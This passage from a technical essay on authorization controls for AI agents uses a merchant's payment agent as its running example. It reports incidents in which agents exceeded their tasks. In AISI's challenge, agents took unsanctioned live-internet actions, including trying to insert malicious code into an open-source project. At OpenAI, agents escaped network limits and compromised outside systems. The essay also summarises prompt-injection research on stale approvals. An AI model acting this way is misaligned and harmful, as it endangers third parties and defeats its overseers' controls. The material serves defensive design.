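The certificate also carries a revocation epoch, a number that the system raises whenever it withdraws authority. The broker rejects any certificate with an older number, so one change can cancel a batch of approvals. The new number takes time to reach the brokers. In a test on one workstation, it arrived within 12.4 milliseconds in 95% of cases. It would take longer on a network with distant offices.

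He and Yu report that the broker's verification takes a median of 0.15 milliseconds, but that figure covers the signature and the epoch, not the drift check. The drift check has to read live state from a register or a bank, which takes another network request, and the prototype only simulated the systems it acted on. The delay added by the drift check, the most useful part, is therefore still unknown.

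Someone also has to decide how much drift to tolerate. The bank balance changes with every payment, so requiring an identical balance would block almost everything. But changes to the register have to be checked, or the stolen account would be missed. The register could still change in the short gap between the drift check and the payment. Preventing that would require locking the register entry, or using a bank that accepts a payment only if a stated fact still holds.

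### Which requests to count together

A check that counts past requests needs a state key, the label under which it adds them up. An earlier version of ACP's rapid-repetition rule counted all of an agent's requests together. Fernandez found the flaw by testing a transfer from a sensitive account, which normally scored 50 and went to a person. After the same agent had made 11 harmless reads of public data within a minute, the transfer scored 70 and ACP refused it. Each read had scored zero, but together they exceeded the rule's limit of ten, which added 20 points to the unrelated transfer.

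The current version uses a narrower key, a hash of the agent, the action and the resource. In a repeat of the test, the transfer scored 50 again despite the reads. Eleven repeated requests of one kind reached 85, so the rule still affects the behaviour it was meant to catch.

The narrower key no longer catches activity that is spread out. Suppose an agent makes one payment from each of 20 company accounts labelled public, all within a minute. Every payment is the first under its own key, so it scores 35 and goes through. Under the older key, the twelfth and later payments would have gone to a person. Fernandez measured a similar effect with transfers that started at a score of 55. ACP escalated the first three of ten identical requests, refused the next three and blocked the rest. When each request named a slightly different resource, the count never rose, and ACP escalated all ten to a person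 for approval.

The right key depends on the harm a rule is meant to limit. A daily spending limit has to add up all payments from the merchant's account, whoever receives them. A rule against paying one invoice repeatedly should count by supplier and invoice number. A rule against a burst of new payees has to count all new payees together, because a separate count for each would never exceed one. The merchant can keep all three counts, but that takes more storage and requires setting more thresholds.

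ACP's fix is also incomplete, because it still counts refusals for the agent as a whole and a cooldown still blocks everything the agent does. Fernandez defends the shared count, arguing that trouble in one area is a reason for caution in others. That is reasonable when an agent is under attack, but it also means that refusals caused by one malfunctioning tool can block the agent from using all its other tools.

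### Penalties that outlast an attack

In Fernandez's prompt injection test, a system audit went from "ask a person" to "refuse" an hour after the attack. The agent had begun with ten ordinary requests, including one legitimate transfer that ACP refused because the account was restricted. Injected instructions then caused two more refused transfers. That made three refusals in ten minutes, so ACP blocked the agent's next six requests, including three audits.

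The block lasted only five minutes, but the extra points for past refusals remained for 24 hours. Low-risk tools kept working. Fernandez considers the result proportionate and doesn't count the refused audit as an error, since audits needed human review anyway. But a supervisor could have approved the audit before the attack, whereas afterwards the request never reached the supervisor. Under ACP's rules, each refused audit also counts as a new refusal, so an agent that keeps trying to do its job extends the 24 hours and can trigger another cooldown.

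The attacker in this test got no money, but the owner could not use the agent for a while, and anyone able to put text in front of the agent could cause the same loss again. For the merchant, a few hostile emails on the last day of the month could delay wages and supplier payments. Most of the harm falls on innocent people, because an attacker can send the next email from a new address. AGENTCAP's trust scores are open to the same abuse.

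Whether a penalty is worth this risk depends on how the system checks actions. If it allows payments only to a fixed list of recipients, and the thief's account isn't on the list, the hundredth attempt will fail just as the first did, so a lockout adds little. If a model judges each action, it may occasionally approve a harmful one, so limiting the number of attempts reduces the danger.

There are less disruptive ways to contain a misled agent. The merchant can end the session that read the email and start a new one without that text, which removes the cause of the repeated attempts. The system could also count refusals by the source of the argument values, so that the penalty would apply to requests using values from the email and not to the agent's other work, but this requires reliable records of where each value came from. At the least, a person should be able to clear the record of refusals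 after an investigation.

### Speed

Computing an ACP decision takes between 739 and 832 nanoseconds. Looking up the agent's history takes far longer once the record leaves the program's own memory. Fernandez ran 10,000 requests from 500 agents against three kinds of store:

| Store | Trips to the store per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own memory | None over a network | About 376,000 |
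| Redis, one command at a time | 7 to 8 | About 2,300 |
| Redis, with commands sent in batches | 2 | About 4,200 |

Redis is a common database that keeps its data in memory, and here it ran on the same machine. Adding an artificial delay of 5 milliseconds to each of the four lookups, to simulate a more distant database, reduced throughput further, to about 470 requests a second.

Keeping the record in one program's memory is the fastest option, but it is rarely usable for tracking spending. The record disappears when the program restarts, which would reset the day's total to zero, and a second copy of the program would keep its own count.

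The batched Redis test read the history in one batch, made the decision, and then wrote the result in another. Unless something else locks the agent's record, a second request can read the old counts between the two batches, as payment B did. ACP's guarantee depends on a store that prevents this, and Fernandez acknowledges that it fails with a weaker one. A store that did the reads and writes in a single step would probably handle fewer than 4,200 requests a second.

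Even 470 requests a second is about 40 million a day, and the 20-millisecond delay behind that figure is short compared with the time a model takes to propose a call. The merchant with 200 invoices a month would never notice. Throughput matters to a company that runs thousands of agents through one gateway, especially when many of them share a budget and have to wait for the same record.

### When the store is down

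ACP fails closed when any internal component fails. If it can't write its decision to the record, it treats the permission as never issued. For a spending limit this is the only safe choice, since a check that can't read the total spent can't determine whether any money is left. But anyone who can overload the data store can therefore stop every payment.

He and Yu sort actions into levels by their possible consequences. When the broker can't get fresh revocation data, it rejects actions at the high-consequence levels, which include rolling back software and changing firewall rules. The merchant's agent could likewise keep reading email and preparing payments while the store is down, then send the payments once it is back.

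Keeping several copies of the store reduces outages, but if the copies take a moment to synchronise, two gateways may read different histories for the same agent and reach different decisions, as Fernandez warns. Schrock therefore requires everything that spends from one budget to use one authoritative store, and rules out reconciling separate records afterwards, which can reveal an overspend but can't prevent it.

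A company that can't meet that requirement can divide the budget in advance. Two gateways with 2,500 euros each need no contact with each other, and together they can't exceed 5,000. But neither could then pay the 4,200-euro invoice, even on a day with no other bills.

### Which actions need a record

An admission controller can check a token's signature and expiry, or a single payment's amount, without remembering past requests. It can also compare the recipient with the supplier register this way, as long as the register is current.

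A rule that depends on history doesn't always need an exact record. If one copy of the record lags and a repetition rule triggers at the twelfth request instead of the eleventh, little is lost, because someone chose the threshold by judgement. A fast, loosely synchronised store is good enough for such a rule. A spending limit or a single-use permission needs an exact record, because each error lets through a payment that should have been blocked.

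The system has to record some harmless actions even though it doesn't check them. A rule against sending external email after reading a confidential file works only if the system recorded the read. Leaving reads out of the record to save time would disable the rule without any visible error.

The strict version is worth the extra work and delay for actions that are hard to reverse and that draw on something limited or shared, such as money, stock or access rights. To enforce the daily limit on everything the agent pays, a small merchant would need only one lock around `send_payment`, a total in an ordinary database and a reservation before each call to the bank. At 200 payments a month, no payment would wait long for the lock.

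## When a tool does more than the check can see

A lock around `send_payment` can protect the merchant's daily limit because the call contains everything the rule needs, including the amount. Suppose the merchant also gives the agent a command line to sort invoices into folders and run the scripts that prepare the monthly accounts. A command such as `make report` contains no recipient or amount. It runs whatever instructions someone has saved under that name, which might print a summary, delete last year's invoices or contact the bank. An admission check examines a description of an action, and for some tools that description doesn't specify most of what the action will do.

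### Six tools, from a payment to a mouse click

| Tool | What a check can decide from the call | What the merchant takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Typed payment call | Whether to allow this recipient and amount | The payment tool does this and nothing else |
| Database query | Whether to allow this operation on these tables | How many records match, and what the database does automatically afterwards |
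| Web request | Whether to allow this address and this data | What the remote server does in response |
| Shell command | Whether to allow this program with these arguments | What the program does with the files it finds |
| Program the agent wrote | Whether to run it, and with which permissions | Nearly everything the code does |
| Mouse click | Whether to allow a click at this position | What is under the pointer at that moment |

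A typed call has a fixed set of arguments, each with a defined meaning, but the merchant still has to trust the code behind it. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, treats that code as something that checking the arguments can't reveal. A dishonest tool could pass the check and then start other programs. A typed call can also be too broad. In an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), a user asks an agent to clean up old records, and the agent calls `delete_records` with a wildcard, a pattern that can match any number of records.

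A check can read a database query and confirm that it changes only the supplier table. But a query that changes the payment terms of every supplier whose name starts with "Pack" might affect one supplier or forty, depending on what the table contains. Databases can also run stored instructions that don't appear in the query whenever a record changes. One safeguard is to have the database make the change provisionally, count the altered records, and cancel the change if the count is too high.

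A check can compare a web request's address with a list of permitted sites, but it can't determine what the server will do. Even a request that only fetches something can send data in its address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, analyses eleven attacks on real agents. In one, an application leaked its user's conversations through requests that appeared only to load images.

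The effects of shell commands are even harder to check in advance. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a shell tool whose side effects are "anything the command does". The tool refuses several destructive commands by name, but it doesn't track which files other commands change. CapScope's tests showed that lists of forbidden commands offer little protection against ordinary-looking actions.

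A check can scan a program the agent writes for suspicious parts, but computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can determine what every program will do. The call that starts the program may also contain only a file name rather than the code. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent whose tool for running code could in theory do any task, which makes its other eight tools shortcuts. So giving the merchant's agent a narrow payment tool doesn't limit its payments if it can also run code that reaches the bank.

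A mouse click may consist of only two coordinates. The button at that position could be "Save draft" when the check runs and "Pay now" a second later, after the page finishes loading. Querying the browser for the button at that position makes the click more like a typed call, but the check then depends on the button's label, and a button marked "Continue" may place an order.

### The further effects of an allowed command

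Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give an example of a command whose effects depend on the workspace. A user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile a project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one workspace, this deletes only files that the computer can recreate. In another, it deletes the source code and its history, because the command runs a file of instructions that differs between the two workspaces. An approver that reads only the request and the command can't distinguish the two cases.

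To measure the problem, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin, with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. They then tested Caper, a system that decides after observing what a command does:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the sandbox (an isolated environment) where the agent works.
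2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the recorded activity into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of secrets.
4. A separate model compares the report with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

| What the approver used | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
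|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the approver still blocked most of the safe commands. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks, and each task ran once, so it may be due to chance, but the fall in false blocks is far too large to be. In a separate comparison in Claude Code, replacing the built-in approver with Caper reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%, with the same agent and approver model.

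Wu and colleagues designed these tasks to hide the danger from anyone reading the command. The gap was smaller on SABER, a benchmark from another group, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% with Claude Code's approver and 19.7% with no approval.

In one of the dangerous tasks, the user asked for a routine database migration, but the command also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which completed the task safely.

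Another way to observe effects is to monitor the operating system, which handles a program's requests to open files, start other programs and make connections, whichever tool started the program. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ActPlane* on 114 recorded violations of coding projects' rules, such as committing code before running the tests. The forbidden action was sometimes the tool call itself and sometimes happened inside a program that the call started. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three kinds of check on tool calls detected 34% to 40%, and almost none of those in which a harmless-looking command started the forbidden action.

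### The same effect by another route

The merchant's agent might be able to pay an invoice through `send_payment`, the bank's website, a command, a script or an MCP server. A check on one of these routes does nothing about the others. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose a way to cover them all:

1. The operator starts from each place where an action takes permanent effect, such as the bank's ledger, and lists every route that leads there. Software then removes the checkpoint from this map and confirms that no listed route still reaches the ledger.
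2. A translator for each route converts the agent's action into a common record with ten fields, including who is acting, the operation, the recipient and the quantity. A 4,200-euro payment to the packaging supplier produces the same record whether the agent fills in a web form or calls a function, so the policy gives the same answer.
3. If the policy allows the payment, the system issues a single-use ticket for that payment by that route. The ticket also records the current state of the account and the history of earlier actions.
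4. Just before the payment takes effect, the system translates the action again and compares it with the ticket, the current state and the current history. It reports success only if it gets a matching receipt.

If the receipt is missing, the system reports the outcome as indeterminate, and the agent has to find out what happened before trying again, as in Schrock's procedure.

Zhu and Wang tie each ticket to one route because routes can have different defaults. For example, the bank's website might send an ordinary transfer while its programming interface sends an instant one. If the agent presents a website ticket through the programming interface, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to request a new one.

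The tests covered 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting a document or granting access, through five interfaces each, for a total of 60 routes. Zhu and Wang ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the software. All 3,464 runs ended as the design required. They also calculated how many scenarios simpler controls would have handled correctly:

| Control | Scenarios handled correctly |
|---|---|
| A check on the graphical interface only | 576 (33.3%) |
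| One policy shared by all interfaces | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| The full method | 1,732 (100%) |

Most of the first figure comes from the 480 legitimate requests, which any permissive system would allow. The rest comes from the 96 forbidden requests made through the graphical interface. The shared policy failed in all 292 scenarios in which the agent switched routes, the state changed after approval, or permitted actions added up to a forbidden disclosure. These percentages depend on how many scenarios of each type the designers included. The tests used synthetic data and no real applications, and the code isn't public.

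Zhu and Wang's guarantee holds only if the list of routes matches the real system exactly, each translator captures everything that matters for security, and information about identity and state comes from trustworthy sources. The place where the action takes effect must also check and act in one indivisible step. In another test, the software rejected all 24 deliberately damaged versions of the list, including five with a route around the checkpoint, but that route was on the list each time. If the agent can also use an old banking app that nobody listed, the guarantee doesn't cover payments through it.

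The method also needs actions that a translator can interpret reliably, so it doesn't cover free-form shell commands or clicks known only by their position on the screen. Zhu and Wang advise operators to limit shell and script access to typed operations or leave it out of the protected system. An operator who wants the guarantee therefore has to give up some of the command line's flexibility.

### Messages to people

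Some harm happens only after a person reads what the agent wrote. If the agent tells the bookkeeper that the packaging supplier has a new account, the bookkeeper may make the fraudulent transfer by hand. Checks on `send_payment` and on the operating system cannot stop that transfer, because the agent does not make it.

ActPlane showed this limit in a test of 361 workplace and personal tasks that asked an agent to do something harmful. Without protection, 106 ended in harm, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The 28 misses included harmful messages, harmful content written to files, and changes inside a separate service that ActPlane wasn't monitoring. Zheng and colleagues also examined 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 software projects and found that 17% dealt only with reasoning, communication or style. Monitoring system activity can't enforce such rules.

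The merchant could check any account numbers in the agent's messages against the supplier register. That would catch a number written out in full, but not a sentence telling the bookkeeper to use the details in the attached invoice. Applying the register check to the bookkeeper's transfers as well would be more reliable, because a false message then couldn't release a payment on its own.

### Services with their own authority

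Suppose the merchant's accounting service pays every approved invoice overnight, using its own bank credential, and the agent is allowed to mark invoices as approved. When the agent approves the fraudulent invoice, it makes no payment call, but the accounting service sends the money a few hours later. The service is a confused deputy because it uses its own authority to carry out the agent's request. A check on the agent can prevent this only if someone has recognised that approving an invoice causes it to be paid.

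A similar gap contributed to a serious incident at OpenAI. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, OpenAI limited its agents' direct network access during internal tests but let them fetch software packages through a shared service, which could also make other internet requests for them. The agents went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper calls this a failure of complete mediation because OpenAI controlled the direct connections but left an indirect route open.

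### Nineteen actions outside the task

An agent whose permissions are wider than its task requires can also exceed that task without getting around any control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported such a case in July 2026. It had run a cybersecurity challenge for agents on a simulated network 122 times, using several models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those runs, that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and the project's maintainer refused it.

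Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had also had the developers' misuse filters switched off to measure the models' full abilities, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The agents were allowed to use the internet, but the intended task needed only a small part of it. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure like the one at OpenAI, where agents defeated the controls meant to isolate them.

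These numbers don't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. The actions were concentrated in a few connected episodes, mostly one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

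AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute is now adding finer network controls, which it already used in its other evaluations, and monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. A rule that allowed downloads only from named sites would have fit the purpose of the original permission more closely. Someone would still have to predict which sites the agents needed and check that those sites could do nothing except supply files.

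### Narrower tools

The merchant could remove the command line and give the agent typed functions such as `move_invoice(invoice, folder)` and `export_accounts(month)`. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving agents tools that fit the user's current task and take typed arguments instead of free-form text. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes agents built this way for a fixed range of work, which cannot access the internet or run arbitrary code.

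Somebody has to write and maintain each function, and the agent can't improvise when a supplier sends an invoice in an unfamiliar format. These limits are acceptable for paying invoices, where most of the work is routine. But a coding agent has to run project code, so it can't do its job with a handful of fixed functions.

As a compromise, CapScope separates a shell command into its parts and allows only listed combinations of program and arguments. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that CapScope's limits on reading apply to its file-reading tool but not to the shell search commands it permits, which can read files outside those limits. They recommend a sandbox where confidentiality matters.

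### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, even when nobody knows what the program will do. If the merchant's accounting scripts run in a sandbox with no network connection, they can't contact the bank, whatever instructions someone has put in them. *AgentKernel* combines sandboxing with a check on the tool call. It uses the call's arguments, where they came from, and the tool's declared needs to determine which system operations the tool may perform. Before the tool starts, it has the operating system restrict the tool to those operations.

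The added delay is small. Caper's sandbox takes about half a second for each allowed command and 1.5 seconds for each blocked one. ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

Refusals cause more trouble, because a generic error alone often gives an agent too little information to correct its action. The agent went on to comply after only 31.4% of detected violations when ActPlane gave no explanation, compared with 97.7% when it gave one. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 compliant runs, mostly because a model had written the rules too broadly.

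A trial run in a sandbox can show that a command changed a file, but not what the change will do next month. A program may behave differently on another date or another machine, and no attacker in Caper's tests tried to exploit this. Caper can undo changes only inside the sandbox, so it has to block requests to outside services or answer them with placeholders. For a bank transfer, a trial run could show the merchant the attempted request but not how the bank would respond.

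### Checks at the resource

A bank that accepts transfers only to payees on the merchant's approved list can stop the fraudulent payment whether it comes from a typed call, a script, a mouse click, the overnight accounting service or the bookkeeper. The merchant doesn't have to find every route first, as long as they all go through the merchant's account at that bank and the agent can't edit the list.

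The bank has much less context than a check at the agent. It receives an account number and an amount, but not the email that the number came from or the task the agent was doing. The merchant also has to keep the bank's list consistent with its own register. When a supplier really does change banks, payment has to wait until both are updated. The bank can't protect the invoice files or the customer database, so each needs its own check.

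### Reversible actions

*Towards an Agent Operating System* suggests sorting calls into reversible ones, compensable ones (whose effects a further action can make up for) and irreversible ones, and requiring a higher level of authorization for irreversible calls. The merchant's agent could then freely draft payments or schedule them for the next morning, but would need approval to send one immediately.

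Reversing an action helps only if someone notices the problem. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. With YoloFS, the agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those ended in harm. Only 22.5% of the tasks ended safely and successfully with YoloFS, compared with 60.8% with Caper, where a separate model decided whether to make the changes permanent.

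Restoring files also can't undo the agent sending a password to someone. On SABER, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, about the same as with no approval.

Scheduling the merchant's payments makes every supplier wait up to a day longer for its money, and somebody has to read the list each evening. Once the bank has sent the 4,200 euros, the merchant can ask for it back, but the thief may already have moved it.

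## Permissions that outlast the task they were given for

When an agent works for the same business for months, the checks on its actions come to rely on approvals that people gave much earlier. Suppose that in March the merchant's agent asks for permission to pay the packaging supplier. The merchant phones the supplier, confirms the account and clicks "always allow". In May the merchant falls out with the supplier over a bad delivery and stops ordering. In June an invoice arrives for boxes that nobody ordered. The agent proposes the payment, and the software finds the approval from March and allows the payment without asking anyone.

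The account is genuine and the merchant did consent to paying it, but for deliveries that have since stopped. Three different things can persist from March and contribute to the payment:

| What persists | Its effect in June | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A live token | The payment tool accepts the call | Expiry or revocation |
| A stored approval | The software doesn't ask the merchant | Someone deletes the rule |
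| The agent's memory | The model is more likely to propose the payment, or less likely to ask first | Someone edits the text |

Short-lived tokens don't stop a permission from outlasting its task if the policy engine issues them from a stored approval. An engine that uses an approval stored in March will issue a new, valid 30-second token in June.

Researchers have paid little attention to ending permissions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. By its estimates, only 72 dealt with what authorizes that information to influence an action. The survey found many ways to grant and check a permission, but almost none to revoke one as circumstances change or let it expire after a time.

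### What "always allow" allows

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eight coding agents to find out what they store after a user approves an action. In the September 2026 versions, four saved a rule that could approve later actions. The researchers then built up approvals from ordinary command-line jobs and tested the saved rules on other actions, all of which would have needed the user's approval before those approvals were given.

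| Agent | What the stored rule matches | Other actions that ran without approval after 64 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool's name | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The program that the command runs | 84% |
| Codex | The beginning of the command | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after one job, presumably because one approval of its shell tool covers every shell command. In Gemini CLI, a user who approves `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes the access settings of one file, creates a rule for every `chmod` command. Codex's rules are narrower, but it keeps them in one file that applies to all projects. The file records how each approved command begins, but not the project, the task or the reason for the approval.

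### How old approvals help an attack

Zhang and colleagues next measured what a history of harmless approvals does to prompt injection. They ran 508 AgentDojo attacks on six models, with a simulated approval system that remembered which tools the user had approved in earlier tasks. They chose those tasks without regard to the attack that followed. The attack success rate is the product of three shares:

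success = (model attempts the action) × (action runs without a prompt) × (action achieves the attacker's aim)

For GPT-4.1 after 64 earlier tasks, this is

40.8% × 99.5% × 68.7% = 27.9%

GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action almost as often when there were no earlier tasks (36.8% of cases), but the approval system stopped every attempt. The growing list of approvals therefore caused nearly all of the increase.

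The researchers then used the same 64 tasks but changed what each approval covered. For the merchant, a tool-level rule would allow any payment. A scope-level rule would allow payments to anyone in a group, such as all registered suppliers, and an exact-resource rule would allow payments only to the approved account. In the last column, approvals from earlier tasks don't count.

| Model | Tool | Scope | Exact resource | Current task only |
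|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because the attacker's action was never part of the current task. The experiment also treated every approval prompt as a refusal. Real users approve some bad actions, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The table therefore overstates how much protection the merchant would gain by deleting old approvals.

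Exact matching removes most of the risk, but it wouldn't stop the June payment, which goes to the account the merchant approved. It also can't detect when something changes but keeps the same name. In live tests with Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, Zhang and colleagues collected approvals for commands and then altered something the commands relied on, such as the contents of a script. Across 55 cases, the stored approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. The researchers picked approvals that would cover the later action, so this figure shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

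### Approvals that no longer match the facts

Such failures have occurred in real products. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, covering flaws that have all since been fixed. In five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. In the other twelve, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval had never covered.

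Agents don't reliably notice that an approval has lapsed. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through. The instructions said to proceed only while the approval and its conditions still held. Without any signal of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorized action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When a notice arrived with the agent's next result, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. When the agents could look up the status, GPT-5.6 Sol usually did and made two unauthorized changes, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked it up in 12 runs and made 22 unauthorized changes.

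A service that rechecks the approval as part of making the change avoids depending on the agent, but it has to examine the approval as a whole. Suppose the merchant's March approval covers the supplier's old account. In June the merchant enters a new account in the register, approves it, then becomes suspicious and withdraws that second approval. A careless check might test separately whether any approval for this supplier is live and whether the account matches the current register. The new account would pass, because the March approval is live and the new account is in the register, even though no live approval covers it. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to satisfy every condition, and gives a computer-checked proof that this rule prevents such mixing, provided the issuers of approvals are honest.

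### Permissions before and after each step

Even within one task, an agent usually holds permissions it has finished using. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this by listing the permissions an agent could use just before each step and subtracting those the step needs. If A_t is the set available before step t and P_t the set that step requires, the total exposure over a task is

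exposure = |A₁ \ P₁| + |A₂ \ P₂| + …

where each term counts the permissions in the first set but not in the second.

Suppose the merchant's agent reads an invoice email, looks up the supplier in the register and makes the payment, and each step needs one permission. With full access, the agent can also delete files and edit the payroll. The four policies that Yu and colleagues compare would then give these results:

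| Policy | Available before each step | Exposure | Part left over from finished steps | Available after the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 5, 5, 5 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Fixed task scope | 3, 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Permissions accumulate | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Permission leased for one step | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed task scope removes permissions that the task never needs. Granting each permission only when the agent first needs it also avoids holding permissions too early. Neither policy reduces the permissions left over after their last use, because neither revokes any. Leftover exposure can be measured by counting the leftover permissions at each step and adding up the counts. If every step needs a different permission, the total for a task of T steps is T(T − 1)/2, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the exposure.

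Yu and colleagues calculated these measures for 12 invented workflows of four to seven steps. The average leftover exposure was 13 under each of the first three policies and zero with step leases. These numbers follow from the workflow lengths and the definitions, so they confirm that the software counts correctly but are not evidence about real agents.

A small test with a real model shows why leftover permissions matter. An agent running Qwen2 7B had to read, draft, send and archive a message. After it sent the message, an injected instruction told it to send another to an outsider. The model tried to send the second message in all 12 attacked runs. It succeeded in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where step leases had ended that permission. The test covered only one task and one small, old model.

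The step lease also relied on a list of the permissions each step needed, which the experimenters had written in advance and a merchant wouldn't have. It would not stop the false invoice, because the agent would pay it while holding the lease for the payment step.

### Closing a permission when its reason ends

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes a system called PORTICO that needs less foresight than a step lease. Someone writes a contract for the task, which lists the starting permissions, the extra ones the agent may request, and the events that end them. Applied to the merchant, it would work like this:

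1. The agent starts with permission to read email and prepare payments.
2. It requests permission to pay one invoice. PORTICO grants the request only if the contract provides for it.
3. The agent receives a handle, a reference that works only for that payment and only while the grant is open.
4. The bank confirms the payment. PORTICO closes the grant, removes the handle from the options it shows the model, and rejects any later attempt to use it.

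Only trusted events, such as a confirmation from the bank or a decision by the merchant, can close or extend a grant. If the model writes that the job is unfinished, PORTICO logs the statement but keeps to its schedule.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never closed them. The agents completed the same work with both. When they tried to reuse a permission after the point when PORTICO closes it, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six other cases with a live model, involving file changes, code history and network requests, PORTICO blocked all six late actions and the other version blocked none. The comparison clearly isolates the effect of closing a grant, but the outcome follows almost directly from the design.

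On a set of coding tasks that often required extra permissions, agents finished 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO, 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools, and about a fifth with only the starting permissions and no way to request more. On tasks from real software projects, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and in all 42 when permissions stayed open. Some contracts closed a permission before the work was done and offered no way to reopen it, and some models didn't ask for a new grant.

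PORTICO depends on tasks having recognisable endings. A bank confirmation clearly marks the end of a payment, but a business relationship may end without a record because the merchant just stops ordering. Someone would have to write a rule for that case, such as closing the supplier's permission after 60 days without an order.

### When the agent itself changes

The agent that uses an approval in June may not be the one the merchant approved in March, because the merchant may have since switched to a cheaper model or connected a web browser. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with identical tool-level approvals, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 35.1% against Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. These results suggest that a merchant who approved all payments while using the first model would take on much more risk by switching to the second, even though the stored rule stayed the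 same.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose fixing two things when a person grants a permission: a ceiling on what the agent may ever do under the grant, and a list of the changes that leave the grant in force. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would be below the ceiling.

The paper lists six kinds of change to watch for. Three concern the agent: its model, instructions or memory; its tools; and the other agents it delegates to. The other three concern its situation: a new phase of the task, outside text that has become a lasting instruction, and weaker checks around the agent. A new phase can matter even if the agent stays the same. For example, an agent can do far more damage when it moves from drafting payments to sending them.

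Below the ceiling, the system can expand or reduce what the agent may do at the moment:

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets. An agent with a good record can therefore gain more freedom up to the ceiling, but only a person can raise the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang give two reasons for this rule. Five hundred correct payments show that an agent is competent, but they don't show that it will resist a fraudulent email. The agent also often produces the evidence of its own success.

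Zhang and Zhang prove that every action stays below a ceiling set by the user if the monitor checks every action, correctly bounds its effects and is out of the agent's reach. They haven't measured how often real grants go stale or how many harmless changes their rules would interrupt. Suspending a grant after any change would be safe but unworkable, since an agent's memory may change every day. Suspending it only when the list of tools changes would miss cases where the agent's model has been replaced.

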